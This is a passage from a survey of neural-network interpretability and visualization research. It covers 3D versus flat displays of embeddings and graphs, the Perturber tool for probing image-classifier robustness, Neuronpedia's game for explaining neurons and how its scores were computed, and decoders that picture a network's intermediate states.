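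| Robust PCA, less sensitive to outliers | 36 | 17 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve distances | 47 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| t-SNE | 49 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Free choice among all four | 63 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

3D added something in only 10 of 272 successful projections, and only for artificial data. It added nothing when viewers could switch to another projection method. If a flat map shows no groups, trying a different projection is therefore a better next step than adding a third dimension.

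The two expert raters also recorded which displays they preferred. One tended to choose 3D, and the other tended to choose flat plots and matrices. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.86 for how well the groups were separated but only 0.46 for which display was most helpful, so Sedlmair and colleagues discarded the preferences.

The study has limits. Sedlmair was one of the raters, and the team expected 3D to do badly. Nobody wore a headset. The colours already showed which points belonged together, so the raters were checking known groups.

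Kraus, Weiler and colleagues (2019) got a much better result for 3D in *The Impact of Immersion on Cluster Identification Tasks*. Eighteen people searched four displays for groups of points, without colours to guide them, and pointed at each group they found.

| Display | Median share of groups missed | Average time | People who liked it best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scatterplot matrix on a screen | 16.7% | 90 s | 0% |
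| Rotatable 3D plot on a screen | 14.3% | 62 s | 33.3% |
| One-metre cube on a virtual table | 0% | 72 s | 50% |
| Three-metre cloud around the user | 0% | 75 s | 16.7% |

People missed significantly more groups with the matrix than with any of the 3D displays. Times did not differ significantly between individual displays after correction for multiple comparisons. Most people preferred looking at a cloud from outside to standing in it, which is relevant to interfaces that surround a user with embeddings.

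The two studies used different kinds of data. Kraus and colleagues created their points in three dimensions, so the 3D displays lost nothing, while users of the matrix had to combine several flat views in their heads. Two thirds of the participants had little or no experience with such matrices. The error rate counted only missed groups, so pointing at a group that didn't exist didn't raise it. Embeddings start with hundreds of dimensions, so Sedlmair and colleagues' data is the closer match. The headset result is more relevant where the structure really is three-dimensional.

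Yang, Tompkin and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Cue Effects on a Classification Accuracy Estimation Task in Immersive Scatterplots*, used activations from real networks. They trained one network to classify images and another to answer questions about short texts, and saved copies at different stages of training. They projected the activations of each copy's last hidden layer with t-SNE and colored each point by its correct label. In an accurate network, the colors form separate clusters.

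Thirty-two people estimated the networks' accuracy from these plots on a screen and in a headset. Rotating or walking around a plot generally reduced their errors, but adding shading or perspective to motion sometimes increased them. The third dimension, the headset and motion all made people slower. Most effects on error were small, and because the flat plots were always still images, the study can't cleanly separate the value of a third dimension from the value of moving. The experiment is useful as a test of how people read such maps, but nobody would need a headset for the task itself because a computer can calculate a network's accuracy exactly.

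### Searching and comparing distances

People often use an embedding map to find an item or learn what is closest to it. According to Sedlmair and colleagues, Westerman and Cribbin found that people searched a flat map better than a 3D one, and at least as well even when the flat map captured only 50 to 70% as much of the data's variance. Newby, whom they also cite, observed that people could use a 3D map but had trouble judging distances and became disoriented. Sedlmair and colleagues think clouds of separate points may be among the worst cases for 3D, because the points lack the shadows and shaded surfaces that help people judge depth.

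In *Immersive Analytics of Dimensionally-Reduced Data Scatterplots*, Wagner Filho, Rey and colleagues tested flat and headset maps of politicians' voting records by asking people to find nearest neighbours, spot outliers and compare groups. According to a summary by Kraus and colleagues, people were slightly more accurate in the headset, but they were faster with the flat map and found it slightly more intuitive.

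*Evaluating Immersive Approaches to Multidimensional Information Visualization*, by Wagner Filho, Freitas and Nedel, reports that the headset version also required less effort and navigation than the alternatives, but was slow and often made people uncomfortable. The researchers responded with VirtualDesk, which puts the data within arm's reach above a virtual copy of the analyst's desk, so the user no longer has to fly around.

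### Following connections

The evidence that depth helps is much stronger for pictures that contain lines. In *Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions*, Ware and Mitchell (2008) showed people ordinary graphs of nodes and links, not neural networks, on a very sharp stereoscopic display. Two nodes lit up, and viewers had five seconds to decide whether the shortest path between them had two links or three. With stereo vision and a slowly rotating graph, untrained viewers made errors less than 10% of the time on graphs of 333 nodes, and skilled viewers could handle graphs of up to 1,000 nodes. These graphs were about ten times as large as the ones people could read in 2D.

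Their flat graphs had straight links, which often cross, and viewers could not interact with them. In *Path Tracing in 2D, 3D, and Physicalized Networks*, McGuffin, Servera and Forest (2022) made the comparison fairer to 2D by routing the flat graphs' links around obstacles. In some trials, people could also use a mouse to highlight a node's links. Thirty-four people wore a headset to view both flat and 3D graphs, each with 70 nodes and 140 links, and found the length of the shortest path between two nodes. They made fewer errors in 3D (p < 0.0000005), as the team had predicted in a plan filed before the experiment. Highlighting seemed to help in 2D but not in 3D.

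Part of the advantage of 3D may come from the layout. In 3D, the average path was 1.40 times as long as a straight line between its ends, compared with 1.51 times in 2D. McGuffin and colleagues made the 2D layout by projecting the 3D layout onto a plane and separating overlapping labels. A layout designed for 2D from the start might have had straighter paths and narrowed the gap.

People changed their view mostly by turning the graph with one hand, and much less by moving their heads. McGuffin and colleagues infer that a 3D graph the user can rotate would help even without a headset. Ware and Franck had also found that motion helps more than stereo vision in *Evaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Information Nets in Three Dimensions* (1996). When an object turns, its near and far parts move differently across the screen, so a viewer can tell which of two crossing lines is in front.

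An embedding map has no lines to follow, apart from the occasional path of a word through the layers. Attribution graphs, which researchers use to study a single calculation, have many lines, so they are better candidates for a third dimension. But McGuffin's participants only had to count links, while someone reading an attribution graph also needs to compare the strengths of the arrows and read the text on each node. Small text is hard to read in a rotating scene.

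## Changing a 3D scene and watching the network respond

Embedding maps and connection diagrams give a 3D shape to something inside the network. *The concepting and implementation process of the Vis2 CNN project* describes a typical such tool, which draws an image classifier's layers in Unity so that a teacher can unfold their connections or step through ten rounds of training. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a web page that shows the network as flat pictures but makes its input three-dimensional. The user can turn a dog around, relight it or remove its fur, and immediately see how the network's output changes.

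### From the scene to the neurons

Perturber comes with a dog that can morph into a cat and a fire truck that can morph into a race car, and users can upload their own objects. More than 20 controls change the camera angle, zoom, lighting, texture, background, colour and blur, in any combination. Perturber includes a dog because 90 of the 1,000 labels in ImageNet are dog breeds, so a network trained on it has many neurons for snouts, fur and ears.

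Whenever the user moves a slider, the page repeats four steps:

1. A graphics library renders the scene as an ordinary flat picture.
2. The browser runs InceptionV1 on that picture, using the graphics chip in the user's own computer.
3. The page lists the five labels with the highest scores.
4. For each selected neuron (here, one channel of a layer), the page draws an activation map. Red areas show where in the picture the neuron responds strongly, and blue areas show negative activations.

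*Visual Analytics for Convolutional Neural Network Robustness* (Sietzen, 2022) reports speeds from 5 updates a second, when comparing two models on a 2018 MacBook Pro, to more than 40 on a gaming laptop. Some operations are too slow to run at these speeds. Calculating an adversarial attack, a small change to the pixels designed to make the network fail, takes about ten seconds for the first step. The page therefore calculates the attack once and lets the user fade it in and out with a slider.

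Beside each activation map is a feature visualization of the neuron, which the team had to compute in advance. Users can compare the standard network with two retrained versions, and the team saved 17 copies of one and seven of the other along the way. With the original, that makes 25 networks:

> 25 networks × 5,808 neurons × 2 drawing methods = 290,400 images

This took about a month on a machine with two graphics cards, or roughly nine seconds per image.

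The first version was retrained on adversarial attacks, a procedure called adversarial training. The second was retrained on Stylized-ImageNet, photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, so texture is no longer a reliable clue to the label. Both started from the standard network's weights, so neuron 222 in one version roughly corresponds to neuron 222 in the others, unlike in networks trained separately.

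### Taking the fur off a dog

Geirhos and others showed in 2018 that image classifiers tend to rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape. Sietzen and colleagues checked whether someone could have discovered this with Perturber.

They began by morphing the dog into a cat. Changing only the fur led the standard network to name a cat breed as its top answer, but changing only the shape never did.

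Next they cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. The network still named a dog breed when the grid was 7 by 7. One neuron that responds to dog faces looking left kept responding to pieces with strong contrasts, especially around the mouth, but not to pieces with ears.

They then removed the texture, leaving a smooth dog-shaped object, which the standard network classified as a piggy bank. The version trained on Stylized-ImageNet still classified it as a breed of dog. Finally, they reduced the dog to a silhouette and turned it. The standard network's classification kept changing, most of all when the dog faced the camera, while the Stylized-ImageNet version kept classifying it as "white wolf".

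The demonstration is convincing but limited, because the team knew what they were looking for and tried it on only one dog. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) tested the same effect on a larger scale by rendering household objects and fruit with the skins of animals such as zebras and crocodiles. The new textures lowered the network's accuracy by 90 to 95% on pictures it had classified correctly before.

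### Five researchers at play

To see whether Perturber could reveal anything new, Sietzen and colleagues gave it to five machine learning researchers (four doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher). Four shared their screens in video calls of about an hour, thinking aloud and saying before each change what they expected. The fifth sent a written report.

Three of the five are co-authors of the paper, though one joined the project only after the session. The other two, who are thanked by name in the paper, were Geirhos and Zimmermann, whose doubts about feature visualization were described earlier. All five had a professional interest in how classifiers fail, and some had helped design the tool, so their praise for it is weak evidence. But anyone can check their observations about networks.

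The adversarially trained network surprised participants most. Three found that zooming or rotating the object easily disrupted its predictions, and two found that it was very sensitive to the background. One might expect a network trained to withstand attacks to cope better with other changes too. In the race car scene, blurring the background hardly affected the standard network. The adversarially trained network gave "racer" a probability of 11% on grass and 7% on plain green.

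One participant expected blur to affect the Stylized-ImageNet version more than the standard network, but saw no such difference. Another attacked the fire truck to make the networks classify it as a badger, and concluded that attacks affect only the standard network. That conclusion was too strong, because the probability of "fire engine" fell in both networks, to 0.1% in the standard one and 6% in the adversarially trained one.

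### Measuring what they thought they saw

Sietzen and colleagues then tested two of the observations on a different design, ResNet50, comparing a standard copy with an adversarially trained one.

For backgrounds, they used a test from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), in which objects cut out of ImageNet photographs are pasted onto other backgrounds. The test has nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, so random guessing is right 11.1% of the time. It uses adversarial backgrounds, chosen because they mislead a classifier.

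| | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Standard ResNet50 | 22.3% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 12.3% |
| Guessing | 11.1% |

The adversarially trained network did barely better than chance. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs too, so these numbers alone don't prove that backgrounds were the reason.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) addressed this problem a year later in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, without citing Perturber. They pasted each object onto a background from its own class and onto one from a random class, and measured how much accuracy fell between the two. Nine of the ten networks adversarially trained against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change, lost more accuracy than the standard networks did, compared with only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which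 limit the change to any single pixel. In the most extreme case, an adversarially trained ResNet50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy and the standard one lost 9.7%.

Moayeri and colleagues also explain why this happens, using a linear model. Suppose a model adds up two clues, one from the object and one from the background, and each equals 1 in ordinary pictures. It can give the object a weight of 1 and ignore the background, or give each a weight of 0.5. The total is 1 either way. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of ε can lower the total by ε times the length of the list of weights:

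> object only: ε × √(1² + 0²) = ε
>
> object and background: ε × √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71ε

Relying partly on the background makes the attacker's work harder, so adversarial training favours it. But when the background is wrong and its clue becomes −1, the first model still gets 1, while the second gets 0. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both clues by ε at once, which lowers either model's total by ε, so spreading the weights doesn't help. This fits the weaker effect in the ℓ∞ networks. The network in the Perturber follow-up had trained against ℓ2 attacks.

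The second test concerned rotation. Sietzen and colleagues rendered Perturber's four objects from seven angles between −70° and 70°, at two camera heights and two distances, for 112 pictures in all. For each object, height and distance, they took one angle as the starting view and noted the network's scores for its ten best labels. Then they measured how far those scores moved in the other views:

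> fluctuation = sum over views of (distance between the two lists of ten scores) / s

Here, s is the spread of the scores for all labels in the starting view. For example, with two labels instead of ten, if the scores drop from 8 and 5 to 5 and 1 when the object turns, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If s is 2, this view adds 5/2 = 2.5 to the total.

The adversarially trained network had a considerably higher fluctuation score for three of the four objects. This is weaker support than the background test provides, because participants had already played with these four objects and the score measures how much a network's output moves, not how often it is wrong. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks do unusually badly on ObjectNet, a set of household photographs with odd viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds, but that result doesn't separate the effect of rotation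 from that of background.

Even so, moving from play to hypothesis to measurement produced a claim about networks that other people could test, which most attempts in this field lack. The background claim was tested on ResNet50 and held, and it held again in Moayeri and colleagues' larger study. Sietzen also credits Perturber with a third finding. When he froze the early layers of an adversarially trained network and trained the rest normally, the resulting network resisted attacks better with almost no loss of accuracy.

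The team chose only two of the participants' several hunches to test, so we don't know how many of them testing would have confirmed. No comparison group looked for weaknesses with other tools.

### Depth or speed?

Perturber combines a 3D scene with immediate feedback, and the study can't say how much each contributed. Related work gives some idea.

Xiao and colleagues, and later Moayeri and colleagues, studied backgrounds with cut-out photographs, so the background finding didn't need 3D. Blurring, recolouring and shuffling pieces of an image don't need it either. Rotation needs 3D because a photograph of a dog's face doesn't show the other side of its head. Lighting is hard to change in a photograph too. A 3D scene also lets the user change one property, such as the dog's fur, while keeping everything else exactly the same, including its shape.

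A 3D scene can be just as useful without live feedback. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 objects, mostly vehicles, in random positions and orientations. Their classifier recognized the typical object in only 3.09% of these poses, although it got 83% right in ordinary ones. A turn of about 10° could cause a mistake. Leclerc and colleagues' tool also renders pictures in bulk and displays the results afterwards. They placed a coffee mug in 408 environments and found that the network did worst indoors and in cities, where one would expect to see mugs. It did best with skies, fields and mountains because those scenes were less cluttered. Another display showed that accuracy fell when the inside of the mug was visible, which led them to suspect that the network had learned to associate mugs with the coffee inside them.

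So researchers can get surprising results and new hypotheses from batches of pictures, but immediate feedback lets them try ideas faster. Sietzen and colleagues' expert collaborators said that a conventional experiment of this kind takes several hours to set up, so few people would run one on a whim. With Perturber, they can try an idea in a few seconds. Live play also suits questions with no correct answer, such as when a dog that is gradually changed into a cat stops being a dog. Immediate feedback probably helps people think of more things to try, while 3D widens the range of things they can try. To confirm this, someone would have to give one group the sliders and another group the same scenes in prepared batches, then compare how many of each group's hypotheses hold up.

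### Finding the right neurons

Participants made most of their discoveries by reading the list of predicted labels, which they could have done without seeing inside the network. Perturber therefore reveals less about how the network works than its activation maps suggest.

The maps depend on a good choice of neurons. InceptionV1 has thousands, so Perturber offers ready-made groups of up to about 70, taken from earlier research or chosen with another tool for their relevance to dogs, cats, fire trucks and race cars. Sietzen and colleagues say that finding neurons that respond strongly to a particular change can take a long time. Someone studying a less familiar network would have to do this work first. One participant also struggled to interpret some feature visualizations and wanted to see real photographs next to them, a request that experiments by Borowski, who also worked on Perturber,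 would support.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) choose a neuron first, then have a computer find an object that activates it. The neuron belongs to a network that imitates neurons in V4, part of a monkey's visual cortex. Their method adapts feature visualization to 3D by starting with a sphere or a sheet, rendering it, and repeatedly bending the surface to raise the neuron's activation. They can then turn and relight the finished object. One neuron still responded when the object was moderately rotated, but it responded most to light from nearly straight ahead, slightly to the upper right. The curved shape was visible under almost every light, so the neuron must respond to shading as well as shape. Optimized flat images activated the neurons more than the objects did, probably because the objects had no texture.

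### Robots, and an input made of words

Researchers have since applied the same kinds of change to vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered a set of simulated tasks and recorded how often the robot succeeded. They ran the tests automatically, without a person adjusting the scenes by hand.

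| Success rate | Original scene | Camera moved | Light changed | Background changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% |

Newer models do better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0's successor, π0.5, has a success rate of 84.6% across all the changes and loses only 0.8 points when the lighting changes.

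A small response to a change can mean that a network handles the change well or that it ignores that part of its input, and someone who learns about a network by moving sliders could confuse the two. Fei and colleagues also changed the instructions. Rewording them lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only to 81.5%, but this is weak evidence that the model understands language, because on one group of tasks deleting the instruction made almost no difference. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the models usually still went for the soup.

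Transformer Explainer, by Cho and colleagues, is the closest equivalent to Perturber for a language model because it responds live to the user's own text. A designer could replace Perturber's camera and lighting controls with controls for the names in a sentence, its tense, its formality or the order of its clauses, and none of this requires a 3D interface.

Changing only one thing is harder in a sentence than in a 3D scene. Replacing "Paris" with "Ulaanbaatar" changes the city, but also the number of tokens and how often the name appeared in the training data, and any of these could alter the output. A slider for formality would need a second language model to rewrite the sentence, and the rewrite might change the meaning. 3D scenes have a milder version of this problem. For example, removing a dog's fur also makes it look like porcelain. For text, one remedy is to make the same swap in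 many sentences at once, much as Luger and colleagues did with their sentences about misplaced cities.

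## A role-playing game for explaining neurons

Perturber gave its users plenty to do but no way to win. The clearest test of what a goal and a score can add to interpretability is a game that ran until early 2024 on Neuronpedia, the website that now hosts feature dashboards. Players worked on text, and the game's graphics were 2D pixel art whose hats, potions and pets didn't represent anything inside a network.

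### From reference site to game

In the summer of 2023, Neuronpedia was a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, built on data and code from OpenAI, according to its founder (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Within weeks it had become a word association game. Each neuron was a puzzle, with the texts that activated it most as clues. Players either voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one, which received a score. The first campaign covered the 3,072 neurons of layer 6. Each score cost about 24 cents in language model fees, which Lin paid himself, so he limited players to three new explanations a day and later to ten.

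By its public release, it was a full role-playing game with levels, equipment and leaderboards. In a second mode, players checked other people's explanations to earn "Bones", a currency they could spend on hats for their characters and pets.

Unlike Wordle, explaining a neuron has no right answer. Earlier games had got around this problem by comparing players' answers with each other. In the ESP game, for example, two people see the same picture and try to type the same word. *Games for Fairness and Interpretability* (2020) describes this game and proposes using games like it to make models easier to interpret. Neuronpedia compared each explanation with the neuron's actual behaviour rather than with other players' answers.

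### Scoring by simulation

The scoring method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. William Saunders, who devised it, also advised Neuronpedia informally. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the network on 50,000 pieces of text and pick out the 20 that activate the neuron most.
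2. Show GPT-4 these texts with their activations and ask for a short explanation. In the game, players could write one instead.
3. Give the explanation to another language model, the simulator, which has to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text without seeing the real values.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

If a₁, a₂, … are the real activations, s₁, s₂, … are the predictions, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

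> r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

Suppose a neuron responds to "cat", but only when it follows a colour word. The table shows the neuron's activations on a short text and what a simulator might predict from each of two explanations.

| | my | cat | saw | a | black | cat | Score |
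| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | |
| "the word cat" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.63 |
| "cat after a colour" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.88 |

For "the word cat", the averages are 1.67 and 3.33, and the formula gives 66.7 / √(83.3 × 133.3) = 0.63. The second explanation scores higher, even though the simulator wrongly predicted some response to "black".

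If the first "cat" becomes "dog", "the word cat" gets a perfect 1.00, because the text no longer contains a cat without a colour, while the more accurate explanation still gets 0.88. Texts chosen because they activate a neuron strongly contain few counterexamples of this kind, so a vague explanation can score higher than a precise one. The game's founder listed this among its worst flaws. EleutherAI, an open research group, makes the same criticism, noting that a simulator with a broad explanation could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation.

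Bills and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the network ran and measured how much the network's output changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation.

### What beating GPT-4 meant

Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The game was not a controlled comparison, and the players had several advantages, so this even split doesn't show that they were as good as GPT-4 at explaining neurons.

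The players were volunteers, and the first of them came from a forum where many people follow AI safety. Players who liked the existing explanation could vote for it instead of writing a new one, so new explanations probably went mostly to neurons that GPT-4 had explained badly. Players could also read the existing explanation before writing their own.

Players could also try again. In the comments on Neuronpedia, one player apologized for "spamming answers" while testing which wording scored better. Another had replaced a slightly better answer because the site didn't show it beating GPT. Retries didn't necessarily raise the share of wins, since failed attempts may also have counted, but they taught players which wording scored well. OpenAI found that GPT-4's scores rose when it could think of counterexamples and revise its explanations, so a fairer contest would have let GPT-4 revise its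 answers too.

The standard to beat was also low. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the larger GPT-2 model it studied, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht note that the average score in one layer was 0.147 on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. An explanation that scored 0.2 would beat that average but account for only 4% (0.2²) of the variation in the neuron's activations. Lin doesn't report the players' winning margins.

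A high score also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited GPT-4's explanations and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. The auditors also intervened on the neurons and found little evidence that they played the causal role the explanations implied. Some players had noticed the reverse problem, that good explanations could score poorly, and one complained that "the correct answer got a very low ranking".

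The game does show that volunteers will write thousands of explanations, many of them competitive with those of the best language model of 2023. OpenAI's own comparison also found GPT-4's explanations worse than people's.

### "This neuron is a polysemantic mess"

Many puzzles had no good solution because the neuron responded to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. One player found a neuron that seemed to need separate explanations for "shalt thou" and "comes". Others asked for a way to list meanings separately, or for a button to report that a neuron made no sense. The founder had warned at launch that neurons might be the wrong unit to explain.

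*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later study of Claude 3 Sonnet, supports the players' view. Researchers inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 sparse autoencoder features, and found the neurons much harder to interpret because they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. By then, Neuronpedia had added about 3,000 sparse autoencoder features to the game. These made better puzzles than the neurons, though some still had no single clear meaning.

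The comments also show players doing small experiments. One suspected that a unit responded to titles containing "the" or "of", and typed in a sentence about "Itherael the Archangel of Fate" and "Deckard Cain the Elder", two characters from the game Diablo. The unit responded to both uses of "the", though only weakly to the second. The researchers who built HeadVis tested attention heads in the same way, but the game scored players on the wording of their explanations, not on the experiments behind them.

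Lin closed the game in early 2024. He called it interesting but said it was "catering to one facet of a specific research question", and he wanted to serve more researchers. Joseph Bloom, who worked on sparse autoencoders, directed the site's shift to hosting features, searching them and steering models with them. By March 2025 the site held more than 50 million explanations, while the game's players had written about 10,000. Even if each player's explanation had been for a different neuron, they would have covered only 27% of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small, a very small model.

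### Guessing the number, guessing the picture

A forum writer proposed a game that would not have needed the simulator. The player would read a text and guess a neuron's activation. The network would then run on the text, and the score would depend on how close the guess was. In easier levels, the player could also see the activations of nearby neurons. After learning to imitate one neuron, the player could move on to a connected one, and gradually work through a small part of the network.

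This game has a right answer, and each round takes very little compute because only the network under study has to run. A player couldn't win with a vague phrase that a language model happens to score highly. The drawback is that the game produces a skilled player rather than a sentence other people can use. It could still measure how well people can predict a neuron, which *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) treats as close to the central question. The paper argues that if people could predict features well enough, their predictions could replace the real activations and the model would still work nearly as well.

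Two students in Milan, De Santis and Bianchi, built a game for image classifiers and described it in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach for Post-hoc Explainability of CNN-based Image Classification* (2022). They wanted words for the regions of a picture that a network's feature maps highlight. They grouped similar maps. They also hid everything outside the highlighted region, because someone who sees a whole football pitch will label a patch of grass "soccer field".

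The published version, *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues, 2024), reports on 210 people, mostly computer engineering students, who played the game, called Deep Reveal. Players saw part of a photograph and chose its class from a list. They could uncover more of the picture up to five times, but lost points for doing so. Then they typed in what had helped them guess. The game covered 1,954 grouped maps from 50 photographs.

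Some of the labels led to a plausible finding about the network. One of the features for the tench, a freshwater fish, was labelled "person". A separate test, which uses example pictures of a concept to measure its influence on a class, confirmed that the presence of people affected the network's answer. Bianchi and colleagues took this as a sign of slight overfitting, meaning that the network had learned a coincidental pattern in its training photographs.

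Other labels were wrong because of the game's rules. One map for a picture of a church mainly highlighted sky, but players labelled it "steeple" and "cross". They reported what helped *them* recognize a church, which isn't necessarily what the network responded to. In a survey of 165 people, the finished explanations scored higher for informativeness than those from three standard methods, but the survey measured opinions, so it couldn't detect such errors.

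### What people can still add

Neuronpedia was originally meant to use its players' explanations to train a model that could explain neurons well. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained such a model without players. The model writes six explanations of a feature, and another model writes texts to match each one. The first model then learns to prefer explanations whose texts activate the feature over plausible ones whose texts don't. This process is much like the game's cycle of writing, scoring and rewording.

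To test the result, they asked a model to write ten sentences from each explanation and counted how many pushed the feature above half its highest recorded activation. For one layer of the model Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

| Who wrote the explanation | Sentences that worked |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21.0% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% |
| He and colleagues' trained model | 46.1% |

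Newer models probably do better, but the default explanations on a dashboard can be badly wrong. One feature's default explanation was about web development, but a sentence about HTML didn't activate the feature. A sentence about the programming language Dart, written from the trained model's explanation, activated it very strongly.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) got a similar improvement by having GPT-5 test and revise its own explanations. Neuronpedia had explained one feature as detecting negative contractions with "n't". *SAGE* found that the feature didn't respond to "won't" or "don't", and narrowed the explanation to "can't". *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to split a neuron's explanation into separate meanings, which Neuronpedia's players had asked to be able to do.

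Cost also counts against human writers. EleutherAI put the cost of explaining 1.5 million features at about $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent each. A new game that asked people to write explanations would therefore compete with automated methods that are very cheap and already improve by experiment.

The case for people as judges is stronger. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* treats human evaluation as the gold standard and model judges as reliable only to the extent that they agree with people. *C²R* (2026) measured this agreement on 30 features. GPT-5 mini agreed with three human annotators on 97.3% of individual predictions about whether a feature would activate, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. But in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a language model beat human annotators at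 recognizing how a feature changes a model's writing, a task that requires spotting small differences across many texts.

Crowds also make mistakes, which matter most when a concept is rare. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured an error rate of about 13% among paid online raters. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show a lizard, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. Taking the majority of three raters would still leave about 458 pictures wrongly marked as lizards. Showing raters only the pictures that activate a neuron most avoids this but brings back the cat problem, because "animal" fits every picture shown for a neuron that responds only to lizards.

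Oikarinen and colleagues instead used a model that was cheap to run to choose the most informative pictures, and combined the ratings based on how reliable the raters were. This cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. A game could use the same method to decide which puzzles to show, so a few hundred players would be enough to check a scoring system.

Such checks are still needed. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard measures of how interpretable an image model's features are don't correlate with one another, and validated a new one in a study with people. A study by He and colleagues found a related problem: when their program chose from more candidate explanations, the explanations it picked were better at triggering features but worse at describing the features' effect on the model's output. Players could look for these failures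 by trying to write a text that fits an explanation but leaves the feature inactive. Running the network on the text would show whether an attempt worked, and a successful one would be useful even if the player couldn't say what the feature means. AI agents can search for such texts too, so the game would have to show that people find failures the agents miss.

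## Rendering the environment a network represents

Some networks deal with rooms, roads or game levels, and their internal state may describe those surroundings. A rendered scene is a natural way to show that state, unlike the hats and potions in Neuronpedia's game, which don't represent anything inside a network.

### A playable world is an output

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduces a Google DeepMind model that turns a text prompt into a world that a person can explore in real time at 24 frames per second. Its successor, Genie 4, arrived in October 2026. It adds sound and talking characters and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*.

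The world a model like Genie generates is the network's output, just as a reply is a chatbot's output, and not a view of the network's internals. A user who walks behind a house in Genie learns what picture the model produces for that viewpoint, but not how the model computed it or whether it had already stored anything about the back of the house.

A network that generates images of a house may not store a 3D model of it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* explains that Genie 3 generates each frame from up to a minute of earlier material, without an explicit 3D model. *Programmable World Model* (2026) notes that such models may represent objects and their relations only implicitly, and proposes a design in which a simple game engine tracks the world and the video model only draws it. A visitor could inspect the state of such a world,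 but that state would belong to the engine rather than the network.

### Drawing the steps in between

Researchers make an internal state visible with a decoder, a network (or the last part of one) that turns activations into a picture. They train it on activations from a point in the calculation where the correct picture is known, then apply it to activations from an earlier point.

Language model researchers do much the same with the logit lens, which multiplies the activations h at a middle layer by the table W_U that normally produces the model's final scores:

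> scores at layer ℓ = W_U × h at layer ℓ

Barez and colleagues give the example of a 12-layer model that reads A B C A B. The correct next token, C, might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer. They warn that middle layers may store information in a format that the final table can't decode.

In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to produce pictures of the environment a network represents, using Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The network receives the first grid and has to predict the fourth, and its training never includes the second or third.

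The network has an encoder, a block of convolutional layers that it applies three times with the same weights, and a decoder that draws the final grid. Once the network was trained, Wichers and colleagues also fed the decoder the block's activations after the first and second passes. If the network works through the game step by step, the decoder should draw the second and third grids. The rules of the game determine both grids, so the researchers could check the decoder's drawings against them.

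They gave each network a score:

> score = total credit for the intermediate pictures / min(n, m − 2)

Here n is the number of intermediate pictures and m is the number of grids, including the first and last. A picture counts as a match if at least 95% of its cells agree with those of a true intermediate grid, and the pictures can match the grids in any order. The first match with a grid adds 1 point and a repeat adds 0.5. With four grids and two pictures, one match gives a score of 1/2 = 0.5. If both pictures match the same grid, the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

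| Steps in the game | Version of the network | Training runs | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
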